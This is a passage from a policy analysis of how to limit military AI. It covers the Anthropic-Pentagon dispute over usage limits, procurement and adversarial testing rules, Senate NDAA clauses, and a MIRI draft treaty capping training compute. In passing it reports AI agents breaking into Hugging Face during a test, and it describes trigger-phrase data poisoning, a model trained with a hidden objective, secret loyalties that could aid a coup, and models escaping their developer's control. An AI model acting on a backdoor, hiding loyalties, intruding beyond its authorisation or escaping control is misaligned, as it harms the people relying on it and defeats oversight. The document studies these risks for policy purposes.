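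The Pentagon can lower the risk of unexpected refusals by testing a model on realistic tasks and keeping another supplier's model in reserve. It already tests each new version of Claude before deployment, and a deployed model does not change unless someone replaces it. But testing can't find every refusal, whichever supplier's model is used, because a real war will produce requests that nobody thought to try. A commander who wants to avoid refusals therefore needs a model trained for military work more than a contract without limits on use.

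A supplier's refusal also might not reduce the danger, because *another company can take the contract*. Hegseth told Amodei that the Pentagon had many other suppliers that had never raised such concerns. If one of them provides an equally capable model on looser terms, the refusal delays the Pentagon by a few months at most. The danger may even grow if the new model is less reliable.

Refusal would work much better if all the leading suppliers set the same limits. Some of their staff might support this, since employees of OpenAI and Google filed a brief on Anthropic's side in the D.C. Circuit. But the companies were competing for the same contracts, and an agreement among competitors to refuse a customer could break antitrust law.

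### The terms OpenAI and Google accepted

OpenAI announced a Pentagon deal hours after the department said it would cut ties with Anthropic. In its public account of the deal, OpenAI agreed to let the Pentagon use its system for "all lawful purposes" but listed limits on domestic surveillance, autonomous weapons and high-stakes automated decisions. The published wording barred the system from independently directing weapons where law, regulation or Pentagon policy requires human control.

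This limit is weaker than Anthropic's because the Pentagon can change its own policy. Directive 3000.09 also calls only for "appropriate levels" of human judgement, so the clause may allow an autonomous weapon that Anthropic's terms would forbid.

OpenAI relied more on technical limits. It said it would provide its models only through the cloud, keep control of its safety software and involve staff with security clearance. These measures could prevent some uses that a contract alone would not. Amodei dismissed the arrangement as "safety theater" in an internal memo, which Lin's order quotes from a press report. He was criticising a direct competitor, so his judgement needs independent support. It would help to know whether OpenAI's software has ever blocked a military request and whether the Pentagon can have it changed.

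Google accepted looser terms, according to press reports in April 2026. Its agreement for classified work reportedly lets the government use its models for any lawful purpose. The agreement states that the models should not be used for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight, but it gives Google no right to veto lawful operations. If the reports are accurate, Google has little power to prevent the uses it objected to.

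### Who should draw the line

One argument for leaving the decision to the *executive* is that voters elected the president, who answers for the conduct of a war, and did not elect Amodei. Hegseth accused Anthropic of seeking "veto power" over military operations. Private limits could also become unworkable if an operation used models from ten suppliers, each with its own list of forbidden uses. The D.C. Circuit majority took a similar view, writing that the president and the secretary must balance the competing risks, as Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*.

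Some people who accept a company's right to refuse military uses still think it should then lose the contract. Thayer (2026) argues this for the America First Policy Institute, a conservative research group, in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*. He accepts that a company may criticise the government and decline its business, but argues that when the military depends on a supplier, the supplier creates uncertainty by reserving control over lawful uses.

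The claim that it is undemocratic for companies to limit military uses is strongest when a government has no other supplier. In 2022 Elon Musk refused a Ukrainian request to activate his Starlink satellite internet service near Crimea for an attack on Russian ships. Ukraine had no comparable service, so his fear of escalation limited how an elected government could fight. He may have been right about the danger, but Ukrainian voters could not hold him accountable for the decision.

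Anthropic had much less power over the Pentagon. It stated its limits openly before any operation, could not switch Claude off, and offered to help the Pentagon change suppliers. A company that declines to sell on those terms isn't overruling the government, which can still buy from a competitor or build its own model. The real-time exceptions Michael described would have come closer to a veto, because the Pentagon would have needed the company's permission during an operation.

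Supporters of private limits argue that companies have to set limits where the law doesn't. This is a good argument about surveillance. US agencies have bought phone location data from brokers without a warrant, and AI could combine such data into a detailed record of millions of people's lives. The argument also has some force for autonomous weapons, since the main US safeguard is a directive that the Pentagon wrote and can rewrite. An "all lawful uses" standard therefore lets the customer partly set its own limits. A developer may also know more than a general about how its model fails.

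But the public can't rely on companies to protect its interests. Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions while negotiating with the Pentagon, and it could drop the rest under a new chief executive or after a bad year. A company might also refuse something that most citizens would support, such as helping to defend an ally.

*Courts* can stop the government from punishing a company unlawfully, as Judge Lin did, but they can't decide whether Claude is reliable enough to control a weapon. They are also cautious during a war. In April the D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the designation, comparing a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" with judicial interference in military procurement. The court didn't weigh the danger that other suppliers would drop their own limits.

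Congress has the best claim to set limits on military uses of AI. It is elected, it can hear from both generals and developers, and it can impose the same limits on every supplier, so that no company loses a contract to a less careful competitor. A statute would also bind later administrations, unlike Trump's 2026 memorandum on AI in national security. But Congress may not act for years. Until it does, letting suppliers set their own limits is a reasonable stopgap if they disclose those limits in advance and the Pentagon can buy elsewhere.

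Legislators could protect that stopgap without deciding which military uses to forbid. They could amend the 2018 law so that openly insisting on a contract term does not count as a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon could still choose another supplier, and a company that refused would lose the sale but keep its business with other military contractors.

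## Changing what armed forces may buy and how it is tested

Congress can limit military AI without relying on suppliers, by deciding what the Pentagon may buy and which tests a weapon must pass before troops receive it. Such rules need no treaty, and a government can inspect its own forces far more easily than a rival's. But the rules restrain only the country that adopts them, and the officials who want a weapon quickly can often grant exceptions.

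### A purchase from requirement to fielding

*Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, divides a typical military purchase into six phases. The table applies them to an invented example, an army that wants drones to find and destroy mobile air-defence launchers.

| Phase | What the army does | What a drastic rule could add |
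|---|---|---|
| Assess the need | Decides that launchers move before its staff can target them | Proof that a remotely piloted drone could not do the job |
| Specify the weapon | Sets range, price and accuracy | A maximum rate of wrong targets, and orders the drone must refuse |
| Look for suppliers | Invites bids | Exclusion of bids that use a commercial foundation model for targeting |
| Evaluate and select | Compares the suppliers' claims | Tests by people who work for neither the army nor the supplier |
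| Contract and take delivery | Pays for production and issues drones to units | No production money until the testers certify the drone |
| Review | Collects complaints and orders changes | New tests after each important software update |

Goussac and Boulanin want armed forces to write their principles into the specification as requirements that a buyer can test and enforce by contract, because adding them to a finished product costs more. An engineer can design a drone to attack the wrong vehicle less than once in 1,000 attempts while under jamming, but the word "reliable" is too vague to build to. They also recommend that states publish acceptable error rates and test methods, so that suppliers know what to design for. They found that outsiders struggle to establish how states that are speeding up their purchases apply their own commitments on responsible AI.

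Development and use overlap for software. A unit uses the program, reports problems, and gets a new version while the supplier works on the next one. It is clear whether a tank is in service, but a program that changes every month is never finished, so a rule against fielding untested weapons has to specify which changes require new testing.

### The Pentagon's orders to move faster

Directive 3000.09 requires two rounds of senior approval for most autonomous weapons. Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold (2026), in *The NDAA*, explain that two under secretaries of defence and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff must approve a weapon before formal development begins. The vice chairman, one of those under secretaries and a third under secretary must then approve it before it goes into operation. The deputy secretary can waive the process for urgent military need.

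The Department of War (2026), as the administration calls the Pentagon, took the opposite approach in its AI strategy of 9 January. Hegseth told his staff to eliminate "blockers" in testing, certification and contracting, and judged "imperfect alignment" less risky than moving too slowly. He ordered officials to deploy the newest AI models within 30 days of their public release, and to make that speed a primary criterion when buying models. His seven priority projects include developing AI agents for everything from campaign planning to carrying out attacks, and turning intelligence into weapons "in hours not years".

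The strategy also set up a monthly Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. Directive 3000.09 is Pentagon policy, so the board seems able to waive it, although the directive's own waiver procedure might take precedence. If Congress enacted the directive's wording as a statute, it would restrain the Pentagon more, because the board could not waive it.

Trump's national security memorandum of 5 June added to the pressure by giving Hegseth and the intelligence agencies until 3 October to change their purchasing procedures so that they could quickly adopt the most advanced models from several suppliers. Congress had set a much slower timetable for testing. As Basumallik and colleagues point out, the 2026 NDAA gives the Pentagon until June 2027 to write a standard method for assessing AI models and until January 2028 to apply it to its major systems. By then, if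 officials follow the 30-day order, they will have replaced many of today's models several times.

Emil Michael's promised revision of Directive 3000.09 could tighten or loosen it, but the January strategy makes loosening more likely because it requires officials to bring existing AI policy into line with its push for speed. A 2024 law requires the Pentagon to brief the defence committees within 30 days of changing the directive, so Congress could object only after the change.

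The proposed Autonomous Warfare Command could speed up purchases further. According to Defense Daily, the Pentagon used its December memo to seek "acquisition and service-like authorities" for the command, which would presumably let it buy equipment as an armed service does. A commander who both uses and buys the weapons could fix a faulty requirement in days, but would also have a strong incentive to accept weapons despite disappointing test results, so outside testers would matter more.

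### Excluding commercial foundation models from targeting

Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker of the AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the large technology companies, concluded in *Mind the Gap* (2024) that it may be necessary to insulate military systems from commercial foundation models, which are general-purpose models trained on broad data, such as GPT or Claude. Under a strict version of this proposal, the army in the example could buy a program that recognises launchers, but not one that relies on a commercial foundation model to choose targets.

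One of their reasons is security, because commercial developers train these models on huge amounts of text and images from the internet, which an enemy can tamper with. In 2025 researchers from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute inserted 250 malicious documents into the training data of several language models. Even the largest, with 13 billion parameters, then produced nonsense whenever a trigger phrase appeared. This shows that an attacker may not need to control much of the training data. But the researchers tested only a harmless behaviour, on models much smaller than today's best, so they didn't show that an attacker could make a targeting system ignore the attacker's own launchers.

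Khlaaf and colleagues also worry about proliferation, because commercial models absorb personal information that can help someone find and track people, and hostile states can use the same models. In 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to the Chinese armed forces had built a military chatbot from Meta's publicly released model Llama. Keeping commercial models out of American weapons would not stop hostile states from using them, so the AI Now proposal would also keep personal data out of the models. That restriction would apply to the companies' whole business, far more than a defence purchasing rule can cover.

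The ban would make it harder for an enemy to corrupt many weapons at once through a shared model, and it would keep general-purpose agents, whose behaviour is hard to predict, away from weapons. It would therefore reduce the danger of AI systems acting outside their instructions, and part of the danger of accidental escalation. It would not stop narrow programs from misidentifying targets, such as by mistaking a school bus for a launcher.

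An armed force could still use some AI for targeting. Just Security, citing a 2026 book by the journalist Katrina Manson, reports that US forces used Maven in the 2019 operation that killed Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. That was three years before ChatGPT appeared. But the force would lose software that can read a prisoner's statement, a radio intercept and a satellite image together and suggest where a launcher went, a task that narrow programs do badly.

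Opponents can also argue that a military-only model might be less safe. Millions of people probe a commercial model for faults every day, while only a few thousand cleared users might see a secret one. The armed force would also have fewer engineers to repair it and less data to train it on. This objection is strong if a government builds its own large general model, but much weaker if it uses small single-task programs, which testers can examine more thoroughly.

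The rule would affect suppliers including Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, which each received a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million in July 2025. They could still sell models for office work, logistics and training, so they would lose only part of that combined total of up to $800 million. However, the rule might also exclude smaller firms not usually thought of as AI companies, because developers commonly build image-recognition software by adapting a model that someone else trained on general pictures. Legislators would have to decide whether software adapted from a commercial model counts as a commercial model itself.

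### No fielding until hostile testers have tried to defeat it

A supplier's demonstration usually shows that a weapon works when nobody interferes. Under this proposal, independent testers would act as an enemy trying to make it fail. They would jam its signals, feed it false positions and put up decoys, then try new tactics once the supplier had fixed the weaknesses they found.

In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, gives an example of what such testers can find. Engineers spent six days training a detection system on US marines walking around. On the seventh, the marines tried to reach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted for 300 metres, two hid under a cardboard box and one disguised himself as a fir tree. The system had learned to recognise people walking, and its training had not covered these tactics.

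U.S. Senator Mark Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, would make this kind of testing a legal requirement. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, who heads the Pentagon's independent test office, would have to certify each autonomous weapon before it is fielded. The review would include attacks by a hostile test team, including jamming and deception. Any significant software update or move to a different environment would require new tests.

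The certification would apply only to weapons that can select and attack targets "without human supervision", so it might not cover a swarm that one tired officer watches on a screen. The director would have 18 months to publish test standards, but the certification duty has no grace period, so the first certificates might rest on improvised criteria.

US law already bars major weapon programmes from entering full production before realistic operational tests. Cheap drones and software often fall outside it because they don't count as major programmes, and an armed force can buy thousands of drones before anyone decides whether production is "full". Even in a major programme, purchases can go ahead before testing is finished. The Pentagon planned to approve full production of the F-35 fighter in 2019 but did so only in March 2024, mainly because a simulator for the final tests was late, and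 it kept buying the aircraft throughout. Because purchases can continue, a testing rule that delays only the formal decision adds little cost but also gives little protection.

A stricter rule that added three months of tests would have lengthened the F-35's development by about 2%, since Goussac and Boulanin trace it from a concept in the mid-1990s to the first deliveries in 2011. The same three months would quadruple the time to field an AI model under the 30-day order. The Pentagon's test office reported in 2011 that programmes were usually late because of faults that testing exposed in the weapons, and seldom because of the tests themselves. The office was defending its own work, but its point is sound, because an army that skips a test still has the fault and will discover it later.

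The cost of testing would be a serious problem for small companies but would matter little on large orders. Suppose a full round of hostile tests costs $3 million and a drone costs $3,000. On an order of 100,000 drones, the tests add $30 to each, or 1%. On a start-up's order of 1,000, they double the price. The rule would probably push such firms out of the market unless the government paid for the tests or provided shared facilities. The House Armed Services Committee has proposed regional test hubs and a central national list of test sites, which could keep more of these firms in business.

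### Freezing the money until rules exist

Congress could freeze funding for autonomous weapons until the Pentagon adopts binding rules for them. The freeze would give officials a strong reason to write the rules quickly, and it would come before thousands of jobs depend on the programmes. It would not prevent any particular failure, so its value depends on the rules the Pentagon adopts.

Congress often withholds money in this way on a smaller scale. One section of the Senate committee's draft NDAA, *Senate Bill 4784* (U.S. Senate, 2026), limits funds until the Pentagon reports on how it buys software and revises its approach. Other sections restrict officials' travel money. In *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, Field (2026) sees these travel limits and reporting duties as a sign that the Senate is frustrated with the Pentagon.

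A broad freeze would be reckless because over a quarter of the drone request was for defence against enemy drones, and soldiers would die without it. Freezing only the money for machines that coordinate with one another would affect about 8% of the request and target the least tested technology. But that money depended on the stalled reconciliation bill, so by December a freeze would have applied mostly to the smaller amounts in the regular bills.

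The Pentagon could also pay from other accounts. The January strategy relies partly on money that Congress provided in 2025 through the One Big Beautiful Bill and on a reserve that Hegseth can move between projects. A freeze that covers only next year's budget would leave both available.

A freeze would hurt new companies most, because they pay their engineers every month and may have no customer besides the Pentagon. A large contractor can wait a year for a contract, but a start-up may close or sell itself to that contractor. Supporters of a freeze can reply that Congress already causes similar delays by accident. When it fails to pass a budget and extends the old one, the Pentagon generally can't start new programmes or increase production. Legal 500 considered a year-long extension a distinct possibility for 2027. Weapons programmes would then lose much of the time they would lose in a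 freeze, but without any new rules to show for it.

### Weapons that obey the law and serve no single person

In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar of the research organisation Forethought describe three ways AI could help a small group seize power. Leaders could openly make AI systems loyal to themselves, someone could build in a secret loyalty, or a few people could get exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

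Among other remedies, they propose rules that AI systems should follow the law and should not help with a coup. They also recommend that governments buy military AI from several suppliers, and that no single person direct enough of it to take power. In his June memorandum, Trump also asks for several suppliers, but for reasons of speed and supply, so the administration may take this precaution against coups without intending to.

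A buyer could write these ideas into a specification, for example by requiring drones to refuse to attack the national legislature and to stay unarmed inside the country until officials in two separate chains of command approve. If no commander could activate more than 500 of 10,000 armed drones at home, a plotter who needed all of them would have to recruit 20 commanders. Troops abroad would keep their freedom to attack in large numbers, so these limits would do little to weaken the military. But an enemy could try to block the second approval during an attack on the homeland, and air defences would need an exception.

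Requiring a weapon to obey the law in general is much harder. A machine told to guard the parliament building can't easily distinguish protecting the members from imprisoning them. A president may have legal power to send troops into American cities, and government lawyers can write an opinion that almost any order is lawful. The rule would help most against a crude plot and least against a leader who first takes control of the courts and the justice department.

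The January strategy doesn't rule out such a requirement. Hegseth's "any lawful use" clause stops suppliers from forbidding lawful operations, but it doesn't cover unlawful orders. The Pentagon could reject all limits from suppliers and still require a model that refuses to fire on peaceful demonstrators. It is unlikely to do so, given its objections to Claude's refusals.

Testers would also have to look for secret loyalties. In a 2025 experiment, Anthropic researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. The three teams that could examine the model's internal workings and training data succeeded, while the team that could only question it failed. An insider planning a coup would hide the loyalty better than friendly researchers did. Still, the result suggests that contracts should require suppliers to give the government's testers full access.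 Suppliers will resist because that access would expose their most valuable secrets.

How Congress sets up the Autonomous Warfare Command will show how seriously it takes this danger. The Senate committee's version would make a robotics command responsible for training, doctrine and "operational employment", according to Arms Control Today. Control would remain divided if the command prepared units and then handed them to regional commanders, but if it kept the codes for every swarm, one general would have more power over armed machines than any officer has today.

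### What the Senate committee's clauses require

The committee's 2027 NDAA draft largely follows a bill by the Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons and incorporates much of Kelly's, Arms Control Today reports. Apart from the ban on AI decisions to launch nuclear weapons, its main clauses are these:

| Clause | What it would require | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Human judgement | Staff exercise "appropriate levels" of judgement, and commanders can take ultimate responsibility for the use of force | How much judgement is appropriate |
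| Supervision and termination | Operators can watch the system, intervene, stop it and take manual control | What happens when jamming cuts the link |
| Information and records | Controllers get enough data to monitor the system, which also keeps records of how it selected targets | How to record the reasoning of a program that learned from examples |
| Review and testing | Senior officials review the weapon, and the test office checks it against enemies who adapt | How many failures are too many |
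| Incident repository | The Pentagon collects failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Whether units will report their own mistakes |

Kelly's bill defines the "ultimate human responsibility" in the first clause. A commander or operator must be able to understand the situation, supervise and stop the weapon, and ensure that its use is legal. Its version of the incident repository is modelled on civil aviation, where pilots report near misses. It would cover cases in which a weapon picked the wrong target even if nobody fired, and operators could raise concerns without fear of reprisal. The repository could provide failure data, which is scarce in the debate about military AI, although the public would see little of it.

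The termination clause could be the most drastic or have almost no effect, depending on its wording. If operators must always be able to stop an attack, the Pentagon would have to give up every drone that can still attack after losing its radio link. But Kelly's bill requires a means of termination only "to the maximum extent practicable" and "when appropriate given system design". A supplier could argue that the requirement doesn't apply to a drone for heavily jammed areas because it was never designed to have a link. Anyone judging the final law should check for these qualifications before counting its safeguards.

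The committee's text is moderate. It bans no type of conventional weapon and writes into law much of what Directive 3000.09 already requires. The committee also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of AI and autonomous weapons, and it calls for a department-wide system for using AI agents, according to MeriTalk's *Senate Armed Services Committee Advances FY 2027 NDAA With Acquisition, Cyber Reforms*. Democrats who want tighter limits also want rapid adoption. Senator Slotkin's office, in *AI Guardrails Act* (2026), called for the Pentagon to field AI "at speed and at scale".

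Moderate clauses can still matter, because neither the Barrier Removal Board nor a later defence secretary could set aside a statute.

The testing clause would give the test office more work while the administration is proposing to cut its funds by two-thirds. Hegseth had already reduced its staff from 94 to 46 in May 2025. If 20 autonomous weapons each received four significant updates a year, and each update took six testers four weeks, the work would occupy about 42 people full time. That is nearly the whole office, which also oversees tests of ships, aircraft and missiles. If each weapon were updated every month, the work would require 125 people.

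Hiring 125 testers at $250,000 each would cost about $31 million a year, less than 1% of the request for collaborative autonomy. Finding people who understand both machine learning and weapons would be harder than paying them. If Congress adds the duty without the staff, it would discredit the rule, because weapons will wait in a queue or the office will approve them based on the supplier's own results.

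### Whether the clauses will become law

The full Senate never debated the committee's draft. In July, senators voted 50 to 46 to begin debate, short of the 60 votes needed. Democrats objected to the Iran war and to the total level of spending, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. The House passed its own version on 22 July by 219 votes to 206.

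The safeguard most likely to survive negotiations between the chambers is a programme for reporting and fixing AI incidents, because the House bill would create one. Human control has weaker support. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation criticised the House's original draft for failing to strengthen it. The Senate's negotiators therefore had to persuade the House majority to accept clauses on human control that it had not asked for.

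Staff began combining the two bills in September. In early December, Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that the final package might appear within days, with new limits on chip exports to China attached. Negotiators had not yet released it, so it was still unclear what would happen to the clauses on autonomous weapons. Both chambers would then have to pass the package, and Trump would have to sign it. Adam Smith, the senior Democrat on the House committee, has said he is unsure that Trump would.

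If the clauses fail, Democrats could revive them next year, when they will control both chambers. But by then the Pentagon could have rewritten Directive 3000.09 and established the new command.

### The deaths that slow procurement causes

In February 2005 Marine commanders in western Iraq urgently requested 1,169 vehicles that could withstand roadside bombs. Officials in the United States did not act on the request. They broke no rules, but troops kept travelling in vehicles with flat undersides and lighter armour, and soldiers died during the delay. Robert Gates, who became defence secretary in late 2006, made the new vehicles the Pentagon's top purchasing priority in May 2007, and thousands reached Iraq within a year.

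Any rule that keeps a working system from troops under fire can lead to deaths. If a drone that finds rocket launchers arrives two months late, people may die in a town it might have saved, and their deaths won't appear in any record of AI accidents. Goussac and Boulanin accept that armed forces have good reasons to buy AI faster than they buy aircraft.

The vehicles also show why buyers should measure how well their purchases work. In 2012 the economists Chris Rohlfs and Ryan Sullivan compared casualty records and found that units were no safer in these vehicles than in a cheaper type with medium armour. Their conclusion is disputed. If it is right, buying the vehicles quickly saved lives mainly by replacing the worst ones, and a brief comparison might have led buyers to the cheaper type, saving as many lives for much less money.

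Narrow exceptions for emergencies are therefore reasonable. Kelly's bill does not prohibit weapons that intercept incoming threats under human supervision. A similar exception could let troops under attack use an uncertified defensive system for 90 days while testers examine it. The case for exempting offensive weapons meant for a possible future war is weaker, because no one is dying today for lack of them.

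### How a purchasing rule fails

**Waivers** can turn an exception into the normal procedure. The 2026 NDAA requires the Pentagon to notify Congress within 30 days of waiving Directive 3000.09. The notice must be unclassified but can have a secret annex. This is useful, but the weapon may already have been in combat for a month, and the provision gives Congress no power to stop it. A stricter law could make every waiver expire after a fixed period and require a test before renewal.

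An office can avoid certification without a waiver by *relabelling* a weapon. It can add a screen and an operator and call the weapon supervised, or describe its targeting program as decision support. U.S. Senator Adam Schiff's bill, the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, would set design and safety requirements for both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, so an office would gain less by relabelling.

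Armed forces can also avoid assessment by limiting the number of users. Basumallik and colleagues note that the 2026 law's definition of a major AI system covers only systems with at least 500 Pentagon users a year. A program that selects targets for one secret unit of 40 people might never face the mandatory assessment, however dangerous it was. A threshold based on what a system can do would be harder to evade.

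Software updates create the most difficult problem, because people can die if an update is released untested or if testing delays it. On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, a Patriot battery failed to intercept an Iraqi missile, which killed 28 American soldiers at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia. The battery's computer had been running for over 100 hours, and a small error in how it counted time had grown until it looked for the missile in the wrong place. The army had not expected anyone to run the system for so long, and more realistic tests might have revealed the fault. But engineers had already written a correction, which reached Dhahran the next day. If the correction had needed three months of certification, other batteries would have had the same fault for the rest of the war.

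A poorly tested update can also disable a whole fleet at once. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. If an army sent such an update to all its drones, an enemy could attack while the drones were disabled.

A rule could treat urgent repairs differently from changes to how a weapon finds and selects targets. Every update would go through a fixed set of automatic tests, which might take hours, and be installed on a few weapons before the rest. An urgent repair could then go into service while full testing continued, as long as units could return to the old version. An update that changes which targets a weapon selects, or how long it searches without supervision, would have to wait for the hostile testers. The supplier should not decide which kind of update it is.

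## Capping or halting frontier AI development by agreement

Some analysts think rules on weapons are not enough, because a test office that certifies drones has no authority over the general-purpose model that next year's drone software will be built from. They want governments to limit frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time.

One reason to limit frontier AI development is that the same model can serve many military purposes. Arms manufacturers have partnered with AI companies, and Fujimoto and Benz expect them to add frontier models to existing military tools. They also point out that, in its strategy for linking sensors and commanders, the Pentagon relies on AI to interpret information and aims to include nuclear command and control. Neither a treaty on autonomous weapons nor a ban on AI launch decisions would cover all these uses, but a limit on the underlying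 model would affect them all.

A model can also be dangerous before any armed force buys it. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 did so during a company's test.

But most proposals limit only the training of new models and would leave today's models in use. An army could still ask GPT-5.2 for advice in a crisis, despite its record in Payne's simulated wars. A halt would therefore mainly help prevent more capable AI systems from acting outside their instructions, and would do little to reduce the escalation risk that current models pose.

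### The agreement that MIRI researchers proposed

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* contains a complete draft treaty for a coalition led by the United States and China. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, published it in November 2025. Their main aim is to stop anyone from building superintelligence, which they define as AI that could plan and carry out the destruction of humanity. They argue that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, and that no government would accept such a risk from any other technology. They also expect a halt to lower the risk of war, because new AI capabilities could undermine deterrence and tempt states to strike first.

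The draft limits training by compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) that a developer uses to train a model:

| Compute used in training | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | The developer reports the run in advance, uses only approved techniques, and needs written approval from American and Chinese inspectors |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Prohibited |
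| Above 10²³ FLOP, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |

Developers have already exceeded these caps. The Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. Scher and colleagues set the caps low because nobody can predict the scale at which a model becomes dangerous, and because better methods keep producing more capable models with the same compute. The treaty's technical body could allow larger runs for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

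*Registration* would apply to any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips. That many H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so the rule would affect few individuals. States would have 120 days to move these clusters into declared facilities, although big data centres could stay where they are and remain privately owned. Inspectors would track new chips from the factory onwards.

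Inspectors would also *monitor* what the registered chips were doing. They could work on site, install cameras, measure power use and network traffic, or rerun a declared task to check that it gave the same result. If they could not tell what a cluster was doing, its owner would have to switch it off.

The *limits on research* cover methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or cheaper to train, methods for training a model across scattered sites, and better AI chips. Nobody could fund, teach or publish prohibited research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, would stay legal.

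The agreement has no end date. Scher and colleagues would lift the restrictions once researchers had succeeded for several years in making AI systems behave as intended and there were strong controls on misuse. They accept that this could take decades. A state could leave with 12 months' notice, but it would first have to hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. As a last resort, other members could use force against a state that was developing prohibited AI.

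### How long an unregistered cluster would need

The training cap depends on the registration limit. If a cluster too small to register could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in a few weeks, inspectors would miss many violations. The time it needs follows from a simple formula:

total operations = chips × operations per second × utilisation × seconds

The largest cluster exempt from registration has 16 H100 chips and would take about four years to perform 10²⁴ operations at 50% utilisation, meaning that each chip achieves half its top speed during training. In the draft, an H100's top speed is 989 trillion operations per second, using 16-bit numbers. The cluster therefore performs 16 × 989 × 10¹² × 0.5, or about 7.9 × 10¹⁵, operations per second. Dividing 10²⁴ by that rate gives about 126 million seconds.

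H100s run about twice as fast with 8-bit numbers, and the draft counts each of those operations in full. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit training and therefore arrive at two years. The same sum gives the time for the other thresholds:

| Threshold | Time with 16-bit numbers | Time with 8-bit numbers |
|---|---|---|
| 10²² FLOP (monitoring begins) | 15 days | 7 days |
| 10²³ FLOP (cap on further training) | 146 days | 73 days |
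| 10²⁴ FLOP (cap on new models) | 4 years | 2 years |

The registration limit therefore protects the cap on new models fairly well, but not the cap on further training. Someone with $500,000 could download a powerful open model and exceed the further-training cap in two and a half months without registering anything. This matters for military AI because an army that wants a targeting assistant would probably adapt an existing model. To stretch the two and a half months to two years, the draft would have to require registration of any cluster with more than about 1.6 H100s, which would cover many more small owners.

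A cheater could also link several small clusters. Ten groups of 16 chips in different buildings could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 73 days if they worked together perfectly. The draft treats linked clusters as one, but inspectors would first have to find the unregistered chips. This is one reason Scher and colleagues want to restrict research on training across scattered sites.

### What inspectors could verify

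Arms inspectors have usually relied on physical measurements. Fujimoto and Benz describe how inspectors under a 1987 treaty used neutron detectors to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No comparable test shows whether an AI model is dangerous. A compute cap doesn't require one, because inspectors check the chips and the training instead of the model.

The concentrated supply of chips helps efforts to cap or halt frontier AI development. Nvidia designs most AI chips, the Taiwanese company TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes a machine needed to produce them.

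In *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities*, Barnett, Scher and Abecassis (2025) rated how ready each verification method was. They saw no technical obstacle to tracking chip shipments, inspecting data centres or monitoring them continuously. They gave their lowest rating, which means no working prototype exists, to chips that report their own location, chips that enforce limits on their own use, and software that monitors what a chip is doing. Most of the plans they compared for restricting dangerous AI depend on at least one method with this rating. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that chips able to resist tampering by a state would take two to five years to develop. An agreement signed soon would therefore need inspectors inside data centres.

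Inspectors would also have to distinguish training from ordinary use. With 2025 methods, training required chips to exchange much more data than answering users' questions did, so a data centre with slow connections between its chips could answer questions but not train models. Relying on slow connections may work less well for reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and learns from rewards, because the model spends much of its training producing answers.

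### Milder versions

**A prepared ability to halt** would require states to register chips, train inspectors and pass the necessary laws, but companies could go on training new models until governments decided to stop them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, call this an "Off Switch", and want it to lead to a halt. They compare that path with three others and rate the main risks of each:

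| Scenario | Loss of control | Misuse | War | Lasting harmful regime |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Off Switch, then a halt | Low | Low | Low | Medium |
| US government project to dominate AI | High | Low | High | High |
| Light regulation of private companies | High | High | Medium | Medium |
| States deter each other by threatening sabotage | Medium | Low | High | Medium |

These ratings are the judgement of two people who already favour a halt. The low rating for war also seems to depend on the agreement holding. If it broke down and members attacked to enforce it, the agreement could itself cause a war.

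The strongest argument for preparing an Off Switch is that it's useful even to people who doubt that a halt will ever be necessary. Another reason to prepare early is that chips become harder to track as they spread. But leaders might wait too long to use the switch. Scher and colleagues warn that once someone has trained a dangerous model, governments must control its use as well as the training of new ones, which requires much more intrusive monitoring. States could reduce the risk of delay by agreeing in advance which events would trigger a halt, such as a model escaping its developer's control.

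Barnett and colleagues also describe a moratorium on making new AI chips. States could verify it using satellite images and chip factories' electricity use, without inspecting data centres or military computers. In 2025 the researchers expected the world's AI compute to grow tenfold in two years, so stopping production early would have prevented most of that growth. A moratorium would not affect existing chips, so it would achieve less the longer governments waited.

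States could instead cap compute for military AI only. This would spare civilian medicine and business, and governments might accept it more easily as arms control. But a company can copy a model to a military server within hours, so an army that could not train a large model itself could adapt a civilian one with far less compute. The cap would have to cover any model that armed forces use, whoever trained it, and inspectors would need access to secret military networks to enforce it. This version would therefore cost the economy less than a general cap but be harder to verify.

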